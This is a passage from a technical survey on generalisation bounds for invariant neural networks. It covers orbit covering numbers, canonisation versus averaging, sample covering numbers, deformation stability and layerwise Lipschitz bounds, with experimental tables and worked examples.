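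For CIFAR-10 they trained a 13-layer residual network on the original images and on copies shifted by up to 4 pixels or flipped. In some runs they added a penalty on the squared difference between the network's internal outputs for an image and its transformed copy. They also tested a method that needs more computation, which averages the predictions over about 80 transformed versions of each test image. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

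| Training images | No penalty | Penalty | No penalty, averaged | Penalty, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 68.71 | 69.32 | 70.59 | 70.71 |
| 5,000 | 76.74 | 79.08 | 78.40 | 79.65 |
| 10,000 | 85.17 | 86.69 | 86.05 | 86.96 |
| 20,000 | 87.15 | 88.14 | 88.13 | 88.98 |
| 50,000 | 93.65 | 94.50 | 94.26 | 94.78 |

Training accuracy was at or near 100% throughout, so higher test accuracy means a smaller gap between the two. The penalty alone did at least as well as averaging alone, except with 2,500 images, and it needed only about one-eightieth of the computation per prediction.

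Sokolić and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to this experiment. The penalty makes the network only approximately invariant, and a convolutional network already has some invariance to shifts without the penalty. That built-in invariance is unreliable. King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, point out that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of an image, can make a network more sensitive to small shifts.

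### Covering the space of orbits

The base space can be hard to find. Sannai, Imaizumi and Kawano (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks*, give the example of graphs, where the transformations renumber the nodes and there is no obvious way to choose one numbering for each graph. They cover the space of orbits instead. Their transformations form a finite group G, so combining any two gives a transformation in G, and each can be undone. We write |G| for the number of transformations in G.

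Their main term is √(C / (|G| · n^(2/d))) for a constant C, which appears to be an improvement by a factor of √|G|, but the proof they outline gives only a factor of |G|^(1/d). The proof adds a radius r to a term of order r^(1 − d/2) / √(n|G|), and the best choice of r gives a total of order (n|G|)^(−1/d), apart from logarithms. Invariance therefore again acts like |G| times as much data. For inputs of 100 numbers in any order, |G| is 100!, so the factor would be about 10^79 from the stated term and is about 38 from the proof.

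Sverdlov and colleagues also work with orbits and extend the comparison to canonisation. They define the distance between two orbits as the smallest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. The checkerboard and its shifted copy belong to the same orbit, so their orbit distance is 0, although their Euclidean distance is 32. The definition requires transformations that preserve distances between inputs, as shifts with wraparound do.

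An invariant network has a single output for each orbit, so we can treat it as a function on orbits. Its Lipschitz constant doesn't change, because we can apply the Lipschitz inequality to the closest members of any two orbits. The covering theorem then holds with the covering number of the orbit space, provided the true labels are also invariant.

Averaging the outputs of an ordinary network over all transformed versions of an input gives an invariant network whose Lipschitz constant is no larger than the original's. It therefore gets the same covering number. With canonisation the network only ever receives the chosen representatives, so these are what we have to cover. For any radius, Sverdlov and colleagues prove that

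N(orbits) ≤ N(representatives) ≤ N(all inputs) ≤ |G| · N(orbits)

The representatives are inputs, so covering them takes no more balls than covering the whole input space. A cover of the representatives also covers the orbits, because the distance between two orbits is at most the distance between their representatives. The last inequality follows from taking a cover of the orbits and centring a ball at every member of each central orbit. These balls cover all the inputs, and there are at most |G| of them per central orbit.

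The last inequality limits how far invariance under a finite group can answer the dimension objection. For 32 by 32 colour images, invariance under all 1,024 shifts can reduce the number of cells from 10^3,072 to about 10^3,069 at best, so the bound remains vacuous.

A continuous group can do more because it reduces the number of dimensions. Ten points in the plane have 20 coordinates, but only 18 dimensions remain if just their relative positions matter, and 17 if the points may also be rotated together by any angle. *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (2026) ties the size of the network needed to approximate an invariant function to the covering number of the orbits, so this number matters for accuracy as well as for the gap.

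### Where canonisation loses the benefit

Canonisation can achieve the smallest of these covering numbers. Suppose the group changes the sign of a single number, and we canonise by taking the absolute value. Covering the inputs between −1 and 1 takes ten balls of radius 0.1, while covering their absolute values takes five, the same number as covering the orbits. Sverdlov and colleagues prove that a canonisation always achieves the smallest covering number if it never increases the distance between two inputs. Sorting a list of numbers and shifting a cloud of points so that its mean is at the origin both have this property.

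Suppose we map x to |x| when |x| > 1/2 and to −|x| otherwise. This is a valid canonisation, since x and −x get the same representative. But 0.49 maps to −0.49 and 0.51 to itself, so two neighbouring orbits have representatives that are 1 apart. If all the inputs lie within 0.1 of 1/2 or −1/2, one ball of radius 0.1 covers the orbits, but the representatives need two, as many as the original inputs.

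Jumps are often unavoidable. For clouds of points in two or more dimensions, where the order of the points should not matter, no continuous canonisation exists. A common choice is lexicographic sorting, which orders the points by their first coordinate and breaks ties with the second. If a cloud consists of the points (0.50, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.9), and the first point moves to (0.52, 0.1), the cloud moves by 0.02 in the ℓ∞ norm. But the points swap places in the sorted list, so the list moves by 0.8.

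This also matters when an adversary may perturb the input. The network's constant L applies to changes in the sorted list, so even with L = 1 the output may change by 0.8 when one input point moves by 0.02. The complete model, including the sorting step, may have no finite Lipschitz constant, and the margin threshold then gives no protection. *Regularity in Canonicalized Models* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2025) likewise describes discontinuous and unstable canonisation as a problem for machine learning applications.

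### Ten points in the plane

For point clouds in the unit square, Sverdlov and colleagues give a formula for each covering number or for a bound on it. Under the ℓ∞ distance, a ball of radius r = 1/4 is a cube with sides of 1/2, so two balls cover the unit interval along each coordinate. A cloud of ten points has 20 coordinates, so covering the raw space takes 2^20 = 1,048,576 balls.

For the orbits, only the number of points in each quarter of the square matters. There are 286 ways to distribute ten interchangeable points among four quarters, so 286 balls are enough. This is at least 3,666 times fewer than for the raw space. The group has 10! = 3,628,800 members, more than the number of balls in the raw cover, so invariance cannot reduce the cover by the full size of the group at this radius.

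Lexicographic sorting needs at least 2,048 balls. The difficulty comes from clouds whose points all have nearly the same first coordinate. Tiny differences in that coordinate determine the order, so the second coordinates can appear in any order in the sorted list. Sorting therefore leaves these ten coordinates unrestricted, along with the shared first coordinate, and covering 11 free coordinates takes 2^11 balls. The difference from the orbits grows quickly with the number of points:

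| Points | Orbits, at most | Lexicographic sorting, at least | Raw space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 286 | 2,048 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1,771 | 2.1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 50 | 23,426 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

At a fixed radius, the number for orbits grows only as a power of the number of points, while the other two grow exponentially.

A better way to order the points uses a Hilbert curve, a path through a fine grid of squares that always moves from one square to an adjacent one. The canonisation sorts the points by their positions along the curve. Sorting single numbers never increases distances, so the sorted positions are easy to cover. Since nearby positions on the curve are also close in the plane, a cover of the positions gives a cover of the sorted clouds.

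Points that are close along the Hilbert curve are close in the plane, but points that are close in the plane can be far apart along the curve. For example, a simple curve through the four quarters of a square starts at the lower left, goes up, across and down, and ends at the lower right. A small move across the middle of the lower edge can therefore take a point from the start of the ordering to the end. So the Hilbert ordering has jumps, but Sverdlov and colleagues prove that its covering number grows only as a power of the number of points.

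Their theorem gives little information about point clouds of realistic size. For ten points in the plane at r = 1/4, its upper bound is about 5 × 10^14 balls, far more than the 1,048,576 that cover the raw space. For 1,024 points in three dimensions, the upper bound is about 2^2,815. This is less than the 2^3,072 balls for the raw space but more than 2^2,049, the lower bound for lexicographic sorting, so the theorem does not show that Hilbert ordering is better than lexicographic sorting at this size.

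### Results on ModelNet

Sverdlov and colleagues ran experiments on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional computer models of objects in 40 classes, and represented each object as a cloud of points. They measured the distance from each test cloud to the nearest training cloud with the same label. The average distance was 0.382 for unsorted clouds, 0.299 after lexicographic sorting, 0.195 after Hilbert ordering and 0.096 between orbits.

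A covering number depends on the worst case, so the largest of these distances is closer to what the theory describes. The largest distances were 0.730, 0.555, 0.549 and 0.488, in the same order as before but with smaller differences. By this measure, Hilbert ordering was barely better than lexicographic sorting.

They then trained four classifiers on clouds of 1,024 points. Three were fully connected networks, one given unsorted points, one given points sorted lexicographically and one given points in Hilbert order. The fourth was DeepSets, an invariant network that processes each point separately and adds up the results. The table gives the figures for ModelNet40, with training accuracy calculated as test accuracy plus the gap.

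| Model | Test accuracy | Gap | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No canonisation | 0.441 | 0.559 | 1.000 |
| Lexicographic sorting | 0.692 | 0.256 | 0.948 |
| Hilbert ordering | 0.742 | 0.082 | 0.824 |
| DeepSets | 0.755 | 0.039 | 0.794 |

The order agrees with the theory and was the same on ModelNet10. But the gaps make the last three models look more different than they are. The gap falls by 0.174 from lexicographic sorting to Hilbert ordering, while test accuracy rises by only 0.050. The rest of the fall comes from lower training accuracy. Sverdlov and colleagues also tuned each model separately, and the Hilbert model used three times as much dropout as the lexicographic one, which may have reduced the gap.

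Test accuracy differed more between the models when training data were scarce. With 1,230 training clouds, the four models reached 0.307, 0.504, 0.601 and 0.644. Hilbert ordering was about 10 percentage points ahead of lexicographic sorting, compared with 5 on the full training set.

On digits rotated by quarter turns, averaging took only four passes through the network and was 97.3% accurate. Two versions of canonisation reached 95.5% and 96.5%, and an ordinary network reached 94.7%. On a large collection of molecules, however, Sverdlov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between canonisation and training with random members of the group.

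The theory comes with two reservations. The covering numbers appear in upper bounds, which may be far above the true generalisation gaps, and the methods may produce networks with different Lipschitz constants. If an averaged network had L = 10 and a canonised one L = 2, the width term could be smaller for the canonised network despite its larger covering number. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) similarly warns that, although its upper bound for averaging is no larger than its bound for training on transformed copies, the errors need not follow the same order.

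### When canonisation has the lower error

A model with a smaller generalization gap can still have a larger error on new data if its training error is higher. In *Generalization Bounds for Canonicalization*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2025) compare the expected errors directly and find that canonicalization can give a lower error than averaging.

Averaging restricts the functions a model can represent. For a linear function of d numbers whose order should not matter, averaging over all orders gives every number the same weight, so the result is always a multiple of the sum. If we instead canonise the input by sorting the numbers, a linear function can still give each position its own weight, so it can return the smallest number, for example. Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove that canonised models include every averaged one if the original functions form a vector space and transforming the input of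 any function in that space gives another function in it.

The larger class fits the target better, but it has more coefficients to estimate from noisy data. For polynomials on a sphere and a finite group, the expected squared error is, up to constants, the noise variance times the number of free coefficients divided by n, plus the error of the best available approximation.

Polynomials of degree up to 10 on the sphere in three dimensions have 121 free coefficients. Averaging over the six orderings of the coordinates leaves 26. Suppose the noise variance is 1, and the best approximations have squared errors of 0.0001 with averaging and 0.000001 with canonisation. With n = 10,000 examples, averaging has an error of about 0.003 and canonisation about 0.012. Canonisation becomes more accurate than averaging at about a million examples, and with ten million its error is about eight times smaller.

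This reversal happens only if canonised polynomials approximate the target better than its smoothness alone guarantees, a condition Tahmasebi and Jegelka call alignment. Without alignment, their bound for averaging is lower at every sample size.

An experiment tested the prediction on clouds of five points in five dimensions, using a small ReLU network. The target was the largest ℓ1 norm of any point in the cloud. With 10 training examples, the test loss was 0.425 for averaging over all 120 orders and 0.471 for lexicographic sorting, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. With 1,000 examples, the loss was 0.365 for averaging and 0.280 for sorting. Averaging hardly improved between 100 and 1,000 examples, as we would expect if the network could not fit the target well.

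So lexicographic sorting, the canonisation with the poor covering number, had the lower error here. This does not contradict the ordering of Sverdlov and colleagues, which concerns bounds on the gap. In practice, the training loss can help us choose between the methods. If the averaged model fits the training data about as well as the canonised one, its smaller covering number is a reason to prefer it, but if it fits much worse, a smaller gap may not make up for the higher training loss.

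The amount of computation can also determine whether exact invariance is practical. Exact averaging takes |G| passes through the network, which is four for quarter turns but 3,628,800 for the orderings of ten points. In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) find that approximate invariance reduces this computation exponentially.

Exact invariance is also sometimes wrong for the task. King and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 6, which should keep its label under a small rotation but becomes a 9 after a half turn. A network that is invariant under half turns gives both digits the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. King and colleagues propose limiting the change in output to a constant times the size of the transformation, where the constant may depend on the input. The output can then change only slightly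 under a small rotation but enough under a half turn to give a different label.

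## Bounds when transformations only roughly connect the training examples

The bounds for exactly invariant models count orbits, but in a collection of photographs almost every image has its own orbit. For example, no image in CIFAR-10 is a rotated copy of another. Two photographs of cats may still look much more alike after one is rotated, and *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective* (Zhu, An and Huang, 2021) uses this rough similarity to derive a bound. The bound depends on the smallest number of training examples whose transformed copies come within a small distance of every other training example.

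### The sample covering number

Zhu and colleagues define a distance between training examples that doesn't count movement along orbits. A path from one example to another may jump from any training example it reaches to any transformed version of that example, and its length is the total distance it travels between orbits. The distance between two examples is the length of the shortest such path. The sample covering number N(r) is the size of the smallest set of training examples that has a member within distance r of every training example.

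Suppose the inputs are points in the plane and the transformations are all rotations about the origin. Four training points lie at distances 1, 1, 2 and 2.1 from the origin. Each orbit is a circle, so the distance between two orbits is the difference between their radii. Then N(0) = 3, because a rotation maps one of the points at radius 1 onto the other. A rotation also brings the point at radius 2 within 0.1 of the point at radius 2.1, so N(0.1) = 2.

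A route may pass through the orbits of other examples. Suppose one crop of image A is 1 away from a crop of image B, and a different crop of B is 1 away from a crop of image C. Then A and C are at most 2 apart, even if no crop of A comes within 10 of any crop of C. The transformations don't have to form a group. Cropping can't be undone because it discards pixels, so the theory of orbit spaces excludes it, but this definition covers it.

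(The formal definition uses continuous paths that cost nothing where they run through an orbit. Read literally, it makes flips expensive, because no free path joins an image to its mirror image. The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues allows free jumps, and their proofs still work with them, since an invariant model gives the same output at both ends of a jump.)

The cover only has to reach the training examples, so N(r) can't exceed n, unlike the number of cells in the covering theorem.

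### Estimating the number

For every pair of examples, the estimation algorithm first computes the distance between each transformed version of one and each transformed version of the other, and keeps the smallest. The algorithm has to sample continuous transformations. For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, Zhu and colleagues used steps of one degree, which gives 61 versions of each image and 3,721 comparisons per pair. For 1,000 images, that is about 1.9 billion comparisons.

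The algorithm then builds a graph whose nodes are the examples and whose edge lengths are these smallest distances. It finds the shortest path between every two nodes, including paths that pass through other orbits. Its running time grows as n³, so 50,000 images would take 125,000 times as long as 1,000.

Finding the smallest cover from these distances is NP-hard, so the last step approximates it. A clustering method divides the examples into k groups, each with one example at its centre. The cover consists of the k centres and every example further than r from its centre. The algorithm repeats this for every k and keeps the smallest cover it finds.

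Sampling the transformations can only increase the estimated distances, and imperfect clustering can only enlarge the cover, so the result is an upper bound on N(r) for the images used.

### The bound for exact matches

For a class of invariant models with outputs between −B and B, Zhu and colleagues prove that

Rad ≤ 24B · √(N(0)/n)

Rad is always at most B, because it averages numbers no larger than B. The theorem's bound improves on this only if N(0) is below n/576. With 50,000 training examples, fewer than 87 of them would have to generate all the rest exactly. A bound of 0.1B would require N(0) to be less than 1, which is impossible.

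A direct argument removes the factor of 24. Suppose one member of the cover stands for k training examples. The model gives all k the same output, so their contribution to the sum is at most B times the absolute value of a sum of k random signs, whose average is at most √k. Over the whole cover, these averages add up to at most B · √(N(0) · n), and dividing by n gives Rad ≤ B · √(N(0)/n). With 50,000 examples, getting the bound down to 0.1B now requires N(0) to be at most 500.

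Neither version helps with rotations on CIFAR-10. Since no two images are exact rotations of each other, N(0) = n, and even the better bound is just B.

Linear models are an exception, because invariance restricts their weights directly. A linear model that is invariant to mirror reflection must give mirrored pixels equal weights. For independent, normally distributed pixels with standard deviation s and weights of Euclidean length at most W, the formula of Zhu and colleagues gives a complexity of at most W · s · √(q/n), where q is the number of weights that can vary freely. For a 32 by 32 greyscale image, q is 1,024 without invariance, 512 under reflection and 1 under all shifts with wraparound. The values they print for the two invariant cases are smaller than their formula allows. The complexity falls even though no two training images match, but a shift-invariant linear model can use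 only the total brightness of an image.

### Approximate matches and their price

For other models, a Lipschitz constant lets us use approximate matches. If two examples are at most r apart in the new distance, the outputs of an invariant model with Lipschitz constant L differ by at most L · r. This is because transformations, which add nothing to the distance, don't change the output, and the remaining steps change it by at most L times their length.

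Theorem 3.4 of Zhu and colleagues uses this to simplify the covering of a class of functions. Suppose we want to cover the class to within a root-mean-square error of τ on the n training examples. Take a sample cover with m members at radius r. Then it is enough to cover the class on these m examples alone, each weighted by the number of examples it stands for, to within

τ − L · r · √(1 − m/n)

The subtracted term accounts for the error from approximate matching. Each of the n − m examples outside the cover adds an error of at most L · r, while the m examples in the cover add none because each is matched to itself. The root-mean-square error over all n examples is therefore at most L · r · √((n − m)/n).

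Rough connections between examples use up part of the tolerance τ, and the amount used must stay below τ. With τ = 0.1 and a cover containing half the examples, r must be below 0.141/L, which is 0.141 for L = 1 and 0.0141 for L = 10.

Overestimating L makes the theorem less useful, and estimates for deep networks are often far too large. For a network with a true constant of 2 and a product bound of 32, the largest permitted radius falls from 0.071 to 0.0044 if we know only the product bound. A smaller radius usually needs a larger cover. As r approaches 0, the cover grows to N(0), which for rotations on CIFAR-10 is the whole training set, and the benefit disappears.

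Zhu and colleagues suggest that the theorem could reduce the dependence of existing bounds on the input dimension, because a covering bound that grows linearly with the number of examples would then grow only with N(r). They leave applying the theorem to specific classes of models for future work.

### Cover sizes and generalisation gaps

Zhu and colleagues tested whether N(r) predicts which transformations help. They estimated it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared it with the generalisation gaps of ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on the full training set. During training, they replaced each image with a randomly transformed version. Cropping adds a 4-pixel border and cuts out a 32 by 32 square, which shifts the image slightly. Colour jitter changes brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 25%, and cutout hides a small square. The last column gives the gap in percentage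 points.

| Transformation | N(4.9) | N(7.6) | N(7.6), normalised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 954 | 954 | 14.57 |
| Colour jitter | 927 | 372 | 963 | 14.18 |
| Cutout | 999 | 902 | 963 | 12.75 |
| Flipping | 999 | 946 | 964 | 10.33 |
| Rotation | 999 | 909 | 939 | 10.05 |
| Cropping | 996 | 863 | 909 | 7.48 |

Among flipping, rotation and cropping, transformations with smaller covers have smaller gaps, and the order was the same on CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet. Cutout is an exception because its gap is larger than those of flipping and rotation, even though its cover is smaller.

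Colour jitter is the clearest failure. It gives by far the smallest cover but hardly reduces the gap, because darkening images brings them closer together without making them easier to classify. Suppose two images of different classes are 10 apart and the network gives them scores that differ by 2, so L is at least 0.2. At half brightness the images are only 5 apart. If the network's scores don't depend on brightness, they still differ by 2, so L is at least 0.4. The distance has halved and the smallest possible L has doubled, so the L · r term for matching the images is unchanged.

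Zhu and colleagues correct for this by comparing the smallest distance between classes before and after the transformation. In the normalised column, cropping ranks first and colour jitter near the bottom, as they do when ranked by gap. But colour jitter, cutout and flipping have larger normalised covers than no transformation, although each reduced the gap. Zhu and colleagues call the correction heuristic and note that the corrected value can exceed the baseline.

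The covers are also too large for the theorem to be useful at these radii. For cropping at r = 7.6, the approximation adds L · 7.6 · √(1 − 0.863), or 2.8 · L, to the bound, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires L to be below 0.036. At r = 4.9, cropping removes only 4 of the 1,000 images from the cover, and L must still be below 0.32. Larger samples may give better results, since the share of images needed for the cover fell as the sample grew on ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models of objects.

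### The experiments on ShapeNet

ShapeNet also allows changes of view, which show the same object from a different direction. Zhu and colleagues used 24 prepared views of each object and found that changes of view gave a much smaller sample covering number than flipping, rotation or cropping. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 in per cent and the gaps in percentage points, first for training on 100 images from each of the ten classes and then for training on all 30,834 images.

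| Transformation | Test accuracy, 100 per class | Gap, 100 per class | Test accuracy, all | Gap, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.75 | 32.25 | 91.81 | 8.18 |
| Flipping | 69.75 | 30.25 | 92.07 | 7.92 |
| Rotation | 70.25 | 29.50 | 91.85 | 8.03 |
| Cropping | 74.88 | 23.53 | 92.64 | 7.17 |
| Change of view | 78.13 | 14.94 | 94.38 | 3.09 |

On the full set, changes of view reduced the gap by 5.1 points, but only about half of this came from better test accuracy, and the rest came from a fall in training accuracy from nearly 100% to 97.5%. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with cropping still reached 100% on the training images, and its test accuracy rose from 85.43% to 92.52%, so the whole reduction in the gap came from better test accuracy.

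The comparison with the other transformations is also not quite fair. A program can rotate an image using only that image, but it can't show the back of a chair from a picture of the front. The extra views came from the three-dimensional models, so they gave the network information missing from the original images.

Training on transformed images does not guarantee invariance, so Zhu and colleagues also trained networks on the original images with a penalty on differences between the outputs for an image and another view of it. They measured consistency, the share of test objects for which the network gives all 24 views the same label.

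| Strength of penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99 | 91.81 | 8.19 | 62.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.99 | 93.87 | 6.11 | 83.1 |
| 1 | 99.58 | 94.68 | 4.90 | 86.9 |
| 10 | 95.67 | 93.56 | 2.11 | 89.2 |
| 100 | 92.89 | 91.85 | 1.03 | 89.8 |

A moderate penalty made the network more consistent and more accurate. At a penalty strength of 100, the gap fell to an eighth of its original size, but test accuracy returned to its original level. A smaller gap did not ensure better accuracy in a simpler network with two hidden layers of 10,000 units either. Training it with cropping on ShapeNet reduced the gap from 12.23 to 1.58 points, the smallest of any transformation, but lowered test accuracy from 86.67% to 83.55%. Changes of view, which had a smaller cover than cropping, left a slightly larger gap of 2.00 points but gave the best accuracy, 88.28%.

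These experiments support N(r) as a rough guide for choosing transformations, but they do not test the bound, because Zhu and colleagues neither evaluated it numerically nor measured L. The theorem also assumes exact invariance, yet even the most heavily penalised network gave different labels to different views of the same object for about 10% of the objects. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing invariance may raise L enough to cancel the benefit. They also chose the best version of each network by its test accuracy, which makes the reported gaps somewhat too small.

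Another of their bounds does not require an invariant model. It replaces the training loss on each example with the highest loss over the example's orbit, just as the robust loss takes the highest loss over a ball of perturbations. The bound still holds if we choose among several groups of transformations after training. With 50,000 examples, choosing among four groups adds at most about 0.005 to the bound. However, the bound also includes the complexity of the worst-case losses, which Zhu and colleagues say may be hard to compute.

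### Measuring the size of a deformation

Flips, crops and rotations form small families of transformations, but two people's handwriting differs in many irregular ways. *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2013) argues that invariance to a group is generally too weak because most of the variation lies outside the group. An alternative is to limit how much the output changes relative to the size of a deformation rather than to the distance between pixel values.

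A deformation moves the content at each position u of an image by a displacement v(u). If v is the same everywhere, the whole image shifts. If it varies, parts of the image stretch or bend, and the slope of v, written ∇v, measures how much. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, calls a shift-invariant map Φ Lipschitz continuous to deformations if

‖Φ(deformed x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · ‖x‖ · (max |∇v| + max |Hv|)

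where Hv contains the second derivatives of v, and C may depend on the size of the region that the image occupies. The displacement itself does not appear. A one-pixel shift of the earlier image of black and white columns moves it far in Euclidean distance, but ∇v = 0, so the output must not change at all. Stretching a 1,000-pixel-wide image by 1% from its centre moves the edges by 5 pixels, but ∇v is only 0.01.

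A map can be shift invariant and have a small L but still fail this condition. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, and its modulus keeps only the strength of each wave. The modulus does not change when the image shifts, and its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is 1. But stretching an image by 1% changes a wave with 10 cycles by 0.1 cycles and a wave with 1,000 cycles by 10. Mallat shows that the change in the modulus grows in proportion to the frequency, so no finite C works for all images.

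His scattering transform avoids this by grouping the waves into bands that are wider at high frequencies, so that a slight stretch leaves most of a wave's strength in the same band. It takes the modulus in each band and averages it over a window, then applies the same steps to the unaveraged modulus to recover some of the detail that averaging removes. The result also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the Euclidean norm. Shifts can still change the output when the window has finite width, but the bound on this change shrinks as the window grows.

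Mallat's theorem assumes that the second derivatives of v are bounded. *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity* (2022) studies rougher deformations and finds that the critical case is a displacement with a bounded slope. For rougher displacements, the constant C grows without limit as the detail in the images gets finer. The critical case remains open.

### Deformations and trained networks

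The filters of the scattering transform are fixed in advance. Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, extend the analysis to representations that resemble ordinary convolutional networks. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and |∇v| is at most 1/2, the output for an input x changes by at most

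(C₁ · (1 + D) · max |∇v| + C₂ · max |v| / P) · ‖x‖

where D is the number of layers and P is the width of the last pooling window, over which the network averages neighbouring positions. Doubling P halves the part of the bound that comes from shifts.

For images, C₁ grows as the cube of the patch size, which is the width of the region each filter covers. Smaller patches need more layers to reach the same final pooling width, but the number of layers grows only logarithmically. Accounting for both effects, the deformation term should be about three times as large with 5 by 5 patches as with 3 by 3 patches, and about seven times as large with 7 by 7 patches.

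Bietti and Mairal checked these predictions with a two-layer representation of handwritten digits. The distance between the representations of a digit and its deformed copies grew almost linearly with the size of the deformation. Larger patches made the representation less stable, and wider pooling reduced the effect of shifts.

The layers of an ordinary trained network can have Lipschitz constants above 1. The whole bound is then multiplied by the product of these constants, which is 32 for the earlier five-layer network. Measuring deformations instead of pixel distances makes a shift count as a small change, but the product remains in the bound.

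Stability to deformations is only indirectly linked to the generalisation gap. In the framework of Bietti and Mairal, a model's score is the inner product of a fixed representation Φ(x) and a vector f. The length of f limits both how much the score changes when Φ(x) changes and the Rademacher complexity, as the length of the weights does for linear scores. But the complexity bound has no term for deformations, so making Φ more stable does not lower the bound unless a shorter f can then fit the data.

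### Models that are only approximately invariant

Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, allow the model itself to be imperfectly invariant. They consider all transformations that change the loss on every example by at most η. The model is approximately invariant if these make up the whole group, and partially invariant if they are only some of its members, such as small rotations. Their results also cover equivariant models, whose output changes in a prescribed way when the input does.

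The generalisation gap is then at most 2η plus the gap on one representative of each orbit. Replacing an example with its representative changes its loss by at most η, so the training loss and the expected loss each change by at most η. As with exact invariance, the remaining term shrinks as if the training set were larger, here by a factor equal to the number of permitted transformations. The 2η term does not shrink with more data.

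Partial invariance always requires some error. A model that exactly ignored every rotation of up to 30 degrees would also ignore six 30-degree rotations in a row, which make a half turn, so it could not tell a 6 from a 9. Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1 and the model recognises both digits perfectly. Turning a 6 upside down while keeping its label then raises the loss from 0 to 1. This takes six rotations of 30 degrees, so at least one of them changes the loss by 1/6 or more, and the term 2η is at least 0.33. With rotations of up to 10 degrees, the same argument gives a lower bound of 0.11.

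Approximate invariance can also take much less computation than exact invariance. Tahmasebi and Weber show that it is enough to average over a number of transformations proportional to ln|G|/η, where η now measures the error in their weaker sense. In linear regression, setting η to the error that an exactly invariant model would have gives the same bound as exact invariance, up to a constant. For example, ten points have 3.6 million orderings, so ln|G| is 15.1. If the invariant model has 26 coefficients, the noise variance is 1 and n is 10,000, this error is 0.0026, so averaging over about 5,800 orderings is enough, ignoring constant factors.

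### How much invariance to impose

More invariance reduces the gap but can make it harder to fit the data. Petrache and Trivedi add a bound on each effect. Let λ be the share of the group that the model respects. With η = 0 and enough data, the parts of their bound that depend on λ are

(C · λ^(1/k))² + C₁ / √(nλ)

where k is the dimension of the group and the two constants depend on the problem. The first part bounds the error of the best available model and grows with λ, while the second bounds the gap and falls with λ. With k = 1 and both constants set to 0.04, as in their illustration, the sum is smallest at λ = 0.13 for a million examples and at λ = 0.33 for 10,000. More data make invariance less valuable, because the data can replace it.

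Petrache and Trivedi conclude that the best model is the one whose symmetry matches the data's, but the formula does not establish this. If the true labels are exactly invariant under the whole group, a fully invariant model can fit them perfectly, so the best choice is λ = 1. The formula still gives 0.13, because the constant C depends on the group and on the Lipschitz constant of the true labelling function, not on whether that function is invariant. Petrache and Trivedi acknowledge that the bound is not sharp and that the best λ may only become interpretable for specific tasks. Their theory also excludes reordering points, because the dimension they use to measure a group is not controlled for permutations.

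*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of task. In the first, some available classifier labels every transformed example correctly. In the second, some available classifier makes no errors on natural data but may mislabel transformed examples that would never occur naturally, so requiring invariance everywhere can exclude it.

*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) bounds the expected gap for training on transformed copies. The bound has one term for the difference between the original and the transformed data, one for how much the trained model depends on the particular training examples, and one for the model's sensitivity to the choice of transformations. The sample covering number doesn't account for the difference between the original and the transformed data. A transformation that makes all images nearly black would therefore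 give a very small cover, even though it would remove most of what distinguishes a cat from a ship.

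## Estimating the constant layer by layer

Most of these bounds need a value for L that is at least as large as the true constant, or they may be false. For a deep network, the simplest approach is to find a constant for each layer and combine them using a few rules, which gives the product bound.

### Rules for combining layers

If one function follows another, we multiply their constants to get an upper bound. If a network adds the outputs of two parallel branches, we add the branches' constants. If it joins the outputs into one longer vector, the Euclidean constant is at most the square root of the sum of the branches' squared constants. Branches with constants 3 and 4 therefore give at most 7 when added and 5 when joined.

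A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch, so its constant is at most 1 plus the branch's constant. Suppose a network has a linear layer of spectral norm 2, a ReLU, a residual block whose branch has constant 0.5, and a final linear layer of spectral norm 3. The product bound is 2 × 1 × 1.5 × 3 = 9. The residual rule can overestimate the constant. If the branch multiplies its input by −0.5, the block multiplies it by 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5.

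Luo and colleagues prove that we can bound the Lipschitz constant L of a network without loops by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding up the products. Two successive residual blocks whose branches have constant 2 contain four paths, with products 1, 2, 2 and 4, so L is at most 9. We can also split the network wherever all paths meet and multiply the constants of the parts. Each block then has constant 1 + 2 = 3, which again gives 3 × 3 = 9. Luo and colleagues describe this second method as significantly tighter, but it gives the same number unless we have a better bound for one of the parts. It is much faster, however, because the number of paths doubles with every block.

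*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) gives a different rule, which adds each branch's constant to the constant of everything before it. For the two blocks this gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, which is too small, because if each branch doubles its input, each block triples it, and the two blocks together multiply it by 9.

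### Activations and pooling

ReLU, tanh and softplus all have Lipschitz constant 1. The sigmoid's constant is 1/4, so using the older value of 1 in a network with five sigmoid layers makes the product bound 1,024 times larger than necessary.

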